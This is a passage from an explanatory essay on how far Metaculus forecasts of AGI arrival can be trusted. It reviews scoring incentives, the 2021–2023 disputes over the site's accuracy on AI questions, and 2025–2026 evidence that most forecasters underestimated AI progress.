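In principle, long waits also give people a reason to misreport. Someone who thinks AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and who cares only about points received by then, does best by putting almost all their probability before 2050. Their published median would then be roughly the date by which they actually think AGI has a 20% chance of arriving. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked user of another site, CSET-Foretell, who reasoned this way about a question with a wait of only five years. He could earn many points soon if the answer was yes, and he wouldn't care by the time the question could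 resolve as no.

CSET-Foretell's scoring formula made this problem worse. Sempere and Lawsen describe a question with a 10% chance of resolving yes within two weeks that otherwise resolves no after a year. Under that formula, the best answer is 74%, because an early yes counts as if the forecast had stood for the whole year. Metaculus removes this incentive to exaggerate by giving a score of zero for the time after an early resolution. It has also replaced the points system it used in 2021, and it credits Sempere with the idea behind Peer scores.

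Few people are likely to distort their AGI forecasts on purpose, because less than a point is at stake. Carelessness is a more plausible problem. The points system that Metaculus used until late 2023 rewarded people for answering as many questions as possible, so they had a reason to answer the two AGI questions even if they had given them little thought. One forecaster who gives Metaculus little weight on AI guessed that fewer than 20% of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading one long report on AI risk.

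### Other reasons to take care

People forecast for reasons other than points. Sempere and Lawsen note that some spend long, mostly unpaid hours on these sites. Reputation also matters, since Metaculus uses its leaderboards to select its Pro Forecasters and has run contests that could lead to opportunities at the investment firm Bridgewater. However, the AGI questions don't count toward these rankings until they resolve. Metaculus does award yearly medals for comments that other users vote for, so a good argument about AGI can earn recognition now, though the votes reward persuasiveness rather than accuracy.

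Short-term questions give forecasters a better reason to be careful. A question on whether AI will pass a certain test by the end of next year rewards careful forecasting within months, and sceptics score well if no AI passes. Such questions also help to show who forecasts AI well. But the Community Prediction doesn't give those people extra weight, so their skill improves the AGI date only if they forecast it themselves and keep their forecasts current.

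Having forecasters bet real money wouldn't solve the problem of long waits either. Imagine a contract that pays $1 in 2060 if AGI has arrived by then. A trader who thinks this is 50% likely and can earn 4% a year elsewhere should pay only about 13 cents for it, since 13 cents invested for 34 years would grow to about 50 cents. Anyone who read that price as a probability would think AGI had only about a 13% chance of arriving by 2060. A market can correct for this by paying interest on the money that traders tie up, but traders would still have to wait decades for the result.

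The 2022 tournament avoided the wait by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. Organizers can then pay for effort within months. But the reward depends on matching the other group's forecasts rather than on when AGI arrives, so the method works only if that group is trying to get the date right.

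## What does the record of past AI forecasts show?

Neither AGI question has resolved, so Metaculus forecasters' only track record on AI comes from the site's other AI questions. The Community Prediction has done better than guessing on these, but much worse than on other subjects. Most of the resolved questions ran for months rather than decades. Forecasters of most kinds have underestimated recent AI progress, though nearly all the evidence for this comes from people outside Metaculus.

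### The dispute of 2021 to 2023

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a forecaster volunteering for the research group Rethink Priorities, analysed all 259 questions in Metaculus's AI categories. He used the Community Prediction from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime, before the answer was likely to be obvious.

Forty-one of the resolved questions asked whether some development would happen by a certain date. Forecasts on these questions had a Brier score of 0.2027, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. They implied that about 17.5 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would have been 2.5%. But a slow year for AI affects many questions at once, so Dillon treated the shortfall as weak evidence that forecasters expected too much progress.

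Some developments failed to happen for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. On one question, nobody seemed to have attempted the task. On another, a system met the technical conditions, but the question also required its developers to submit the result to a journal, and they had not. The weak AGI question, which includes an Atari game among its requirements, could stay open for similar reasons.

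Dillon also looked at 16 questions about quantities. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about eight answers would have fallen within the middle half of the forecast. Only two did, and both were about the number of papers published on a topic in a year, which is fairly easy to extrapolate. Progress was faster than expected on eight questions and slower on eight, so the forecasts were too narrow rather than biased. Metaculus prints the same kind of range beside its AGI medians, and readers should probably treat it as too narrow as well.

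Of the 41 questions about dates, seven had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast. This is weak evidence of the opposite bias, because questions that have already resolved are a biased sample. Suppose 100 inventions each have a 20% chance of arriving within five years and a median arrival date 15 years away, and forecasters know this exactly. After five years, about 20 of the inventions will have arrived, all at least ten years before the median, and the other 80 can't be scored yet. Anyone who checked only the resolved questions would conclude that these perfect forecasters had predicted dates that were far too late.

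Dillon therefore counted the open questions too. Forecasters had given 11 of the 41 date questions at least a 25% chance of resolving by the time of his analysis, which implied roughly six to eight resolutions. Four had resolved, and a fifth arguably should have. The record was also incomplete because many AI questions were overdue for resolution. The person who wrote them told Dillon that he would resolve up to 40 within weeks, but he had not done so 18 months later.

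The argument became sharper in March 2023. Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, reported that the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.126 across all questions but 0.237 in the category "artificial intelligence". Asked about forecasts made well before the outcome, Grilo gave these scores:

| Time before resolution | Number of AI questions | Community Prediction, AI | Metaculus Prediction, AI | Community Prediction, all subjects |
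|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

A year ahead, the Community Prediction on AI did slightly worse than answering 50% to everything. Thirteen questions are too few to say much about its true accuracy, and the last row is a single question on which it gave 54% to the wrong answer. The Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to people with good records, was far more accurate on the same questions, but the AGI dates come from the Community Prediction. Some forecasters apparently knew something, but the ordinary median diluted their views.

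Grilo also tested whether forecasters change their minds too much. If people update correctly, the squared changes in a forecast should on average add up to the fall in its uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). A forecast that jumps from 50% to 100% has a squared change of 0.25, and its uncertainty also falls by 0.25. One that goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and then to 100% has squared changes that add up to 0.43, for the same fall in uncertainty. If forecasts regularly move more than their uncertainty falls, forecasters are reacting to noise.

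The test found no significant sign of overreaction on the AI questions. The Community Prediction was less accurate on questions where it had moved more than it should have, but this was the only one of 17 correlations for AI that was significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one.

### Were the forecasts "near chance"?

In May 2023, three Metaculus employees, Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred, disputed a claim that the site's AI forecasts were "near chance". They did not say who had made the claim, but it was evidently Grilo, who had written that the forecasts "perform close to random predictions". They also disputed Grilo's figure of 0.237, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) describes their reply as a response to Grilo's post.

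Metaculus objected that the 0.237 came from only a small subset of its AI questions. Its staff combined four AI categories and obtained these results:

| Type of question | Number resolved | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Knowing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (Brier score) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.182 | 0.25 |
| Date or quantity (CRPS) | 88 | 0.096 | 0.103 | 0.172 |

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) treats a forecast of a date as a series of yes/no forecasts, one for each possible cutoff ("will it happen by 2027?", "by 2028?"), and averages their Brier scores. Someone who knows nothing is assumed to spread probability evenly over the range the question allows.

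The staff's main argument about the yes/no questions was that a Brier score depends on how hard the questions are as well as on skill. A forecaster who always says 70% is perfectly calibrated if 70% of the events happen. The squared error is 0.09 when an event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't, so the average is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, slightly worse than Metaculus's 0.207. The staff also simulated their 64 questions on the assumption that the Community Prediction was perfectly calibrated, and it scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

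This is a good defence of the forecasters' honesty about their uncertainty, but it doesn't make the forecasts more useful. Someone who gave the correct answer a probability of 54.5% every time would also score 0.207. A reader learns little about what will happen from such a forecast, even if nobody could have done better.

The forecasters' apparent skill also depends on the baseline they are compared with. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* suggests 29% as a reasonable starting guess for any yes/no question on Metaculus in late 2019. Giving a 29% chance to each of the 41 developments in Dillon's analysis would have scored 0.197, marginally better than the forecasters' 0.203. However, a stricter test in April 2023 used as its forecast the share of earlier questions in the same categories that had resolved yes. This method scored 0.248 on 56 AI questions, worse than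 the Community Prediction's 0.210 on a slightly larger set. The forecasters probably knew something about how the questions would resolve, but not a great deal.

Metaculus forecasts of dates and quantities look better. Metaculus staff calculated a less than 0.1% chance that luck explained the forecasts' advantage over spreading probability evenly across the range a question allows. But an even spread is easy to beat when that range is wide, and the AGI questions allow dates up to about 2200. Mühlbacher acknowledged in the comments that the Community Prediction had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, which fits Dillon's finding about narrow ranges.

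The staff warned that a good record across their AI questions, on topics as varied as company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields, doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast on any particular question. They still considered that record the best evidence available for now.

In July 2023, Prieto published an analysis of a tournament of 111 questions on AI progress, funded by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear answers. The Metaculus Prediction was neither too high nor too low overall, but it underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

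The tournament offered prize money, but its forecasts averaged a score of 0.70, below the site's average of 2.17 for questions about quantities. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers scores zero. About 70% of the tournament's forecasts did better than that, and Prieto concluded that Metaculus "narrowly beats chance".

A Metaculus employee replied that even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats an even spread only two-thirds of the time, because unlikely totals sometimes come up. So the 70% is less damning than it seems. The employee also thought it unfair to compare the average scores, since many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus.

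### Does short-term accuracy carry over to AGI?

Prieto found no strong evidence that forecasts were less accurate at around two years out than at under one year. This is somewhat reassuring, but AGI forecasts often look much further ahead.

Few long-range forecasts have been scored. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* uses 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, an older forecasting site, of which only 1,369 looked more than five years ahead, and 798 yes/no questions from Metaculus, very few of which looked that far ahead. On both sites people overestimated the chance that things would happen, and the bias seemed to grow the further ahead they looked. If this applies to AGI, the Metaculus dates are too early. But the questions covered all kinds of subjects, and the average PredictionBook score (lower is better) improved from 0.162 for predictions under a year ahead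 to 0.140 for those over five years ahead, probably because the long-range questions were easier.

With so little data, people have mostly argued about principles. In one forum thread, a sceptic said that nobody had ever shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, especially for an event with no similar past events to provide a base rate. Another commenter answered that forecasts only have to beat the alternatives, and that on an unfamiliar subject they would trust Metaculus over a newspaper column or a Twitter feed. The sceptic replied that if all of these are noise, they are equally worthless, and gave the example of monthly US employment figures, which they said no crowd or panel of economists can forecast well.

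The defender thought AGI was different because careful study helps people forecast it. By early 2019, some people who followed the field closely were already discussing whether predicting text could lead to AGI, which shows that good foresight was possible. But the evidence is one person's memory of dinner party conversations, and it doesn't show that anyone could have identified those people in advance or that a crowd's median would have reflected their views.

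The sceptic's point about base rates is sound, but calling the forecasts pure noise goes too far. Someone who knew nothing might spread their probability evenly from now to 2200, which would give AGI about a 3% chance of arriving in the next five years. A figure that low is hard to defend after the progress of the past few years.

A related argument broke out in 2022 over Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. He had suggested that Metaculus's AGI dates were too late, and he claimed some credit when they moved earlier. Critics objected that nobody could score him because he had not published a probability distribution of his own. One Metaculus forecaster added that such moves were easy to predict because the median was so volatile. This forecaster gave an 80% chance that the general AI median would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85%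 chance that it would move at least five years later. Both moves happened within a few months. The median was June 2036 at one point in July 2022, July 2043 in September, and March 2038 some time afterwards.

Yudkowsky's defenders replied that it is normal to believe Metaculus is wrong about one unusually hard question, even if it does well on loosely related ones. They wanted people to build their own models of AI rather than defer to a crowd. A critic answered that anyone who says a forecasting method doesn't work should name a better one and compare the results.

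This stemmed from a disagreement about how AI progresses. If AI improves fairly smoothly, people who can predict next year's systems have some of the knowledge they need to predict AGI. Their record of predicting benchmark results is much weaker evidence that they can predict AGI if it depends on a discovery unlike earlier ones.

### Forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Metaculus does not appear to have repeated its 2023 analysis. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a newer review of the site's research, mainly compares the forecasting accuracy of bots and people rather than assessing how well people forecast AI.

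A tournament on long-term global trends, whose report came out in February 2023, provides a small amount of newer evidence about Metaculus users. The public tournament predicted that the largest AI training run by 2025 would use 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a selected group of Pro Forecasters predicted 2.9 × 10²⁵. The largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 8 times the public forecast and 17 times the Pro forecast. Yet both groups expected the world's fastest supercomputer to be more than twice as fast as it was. This resembles Prieto's results, in which forecasters overestimated supercomputers in general and underestimated AI.

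There is more evidence about other groups. Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts had underestimated it by less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

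Some of the largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave a 5% chance of AI solving one within the year. OpenAI published an AI solution to one that September.

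Events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty, so that miss proves little by itself. More broadly, Alexander says that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. He calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because methods that work well on other subjects seem to fail on it, though he notes that some experts don't think there is a problem. The errors have a common cause. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow because progress sped up in 2024 and he was unsure whether the faster trend would last. Misses on a dozen benchmarks may therefore reflect something closer to one mistake than twelve separate ones.

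People who expected AGI soon made better forecasts. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and X posts, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
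| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software problems | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

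Forecasts of FrontierMath scores allow a rough comparison between the AI Digest respondents and the LEAP panel. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025 and were almost exactly right. For LEAP, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel's forecasts were lower than his.

Accuracy over one year is a poor guide to who is right about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made one-year forecasts that were no more accurate than those of people who expected them later. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if one thinks the tests measure progress towards it and the other doesn't.

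Forecasters can also expect progress to be faster than it is. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research and then rapidly becoming superintelligent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

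### Are the AGI dates too early?

The record provides little evidence that Metaculus forecasters habitually overestimate AI progress. Dillon's analysis found weak evidence that they do, but it covered only questions that had resolved by 2021. In the later results, Metaculus users underestimated both benchmark scores and the size of AI training runs. The superforecasters, whose much later AGI dates critics used to cite against Metaculus, underestimated recent progress more than most. The Metaculus AGI dates could still be too early, even if forecasters have underestimated benchmark scores.

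Forecasters can underestimate both what AI will be able to do and how long it will take someone to demonstrate it under Metaculus's rules. The weak AGI question is an example. In March 2023, Leong reported that its median was a little over two years away, around the middle of 2025. AI improved faster than most people expected over those years, but Metaculus still listed the question as open in the second half of 2026. This is weak evidence because it is only one missed median.
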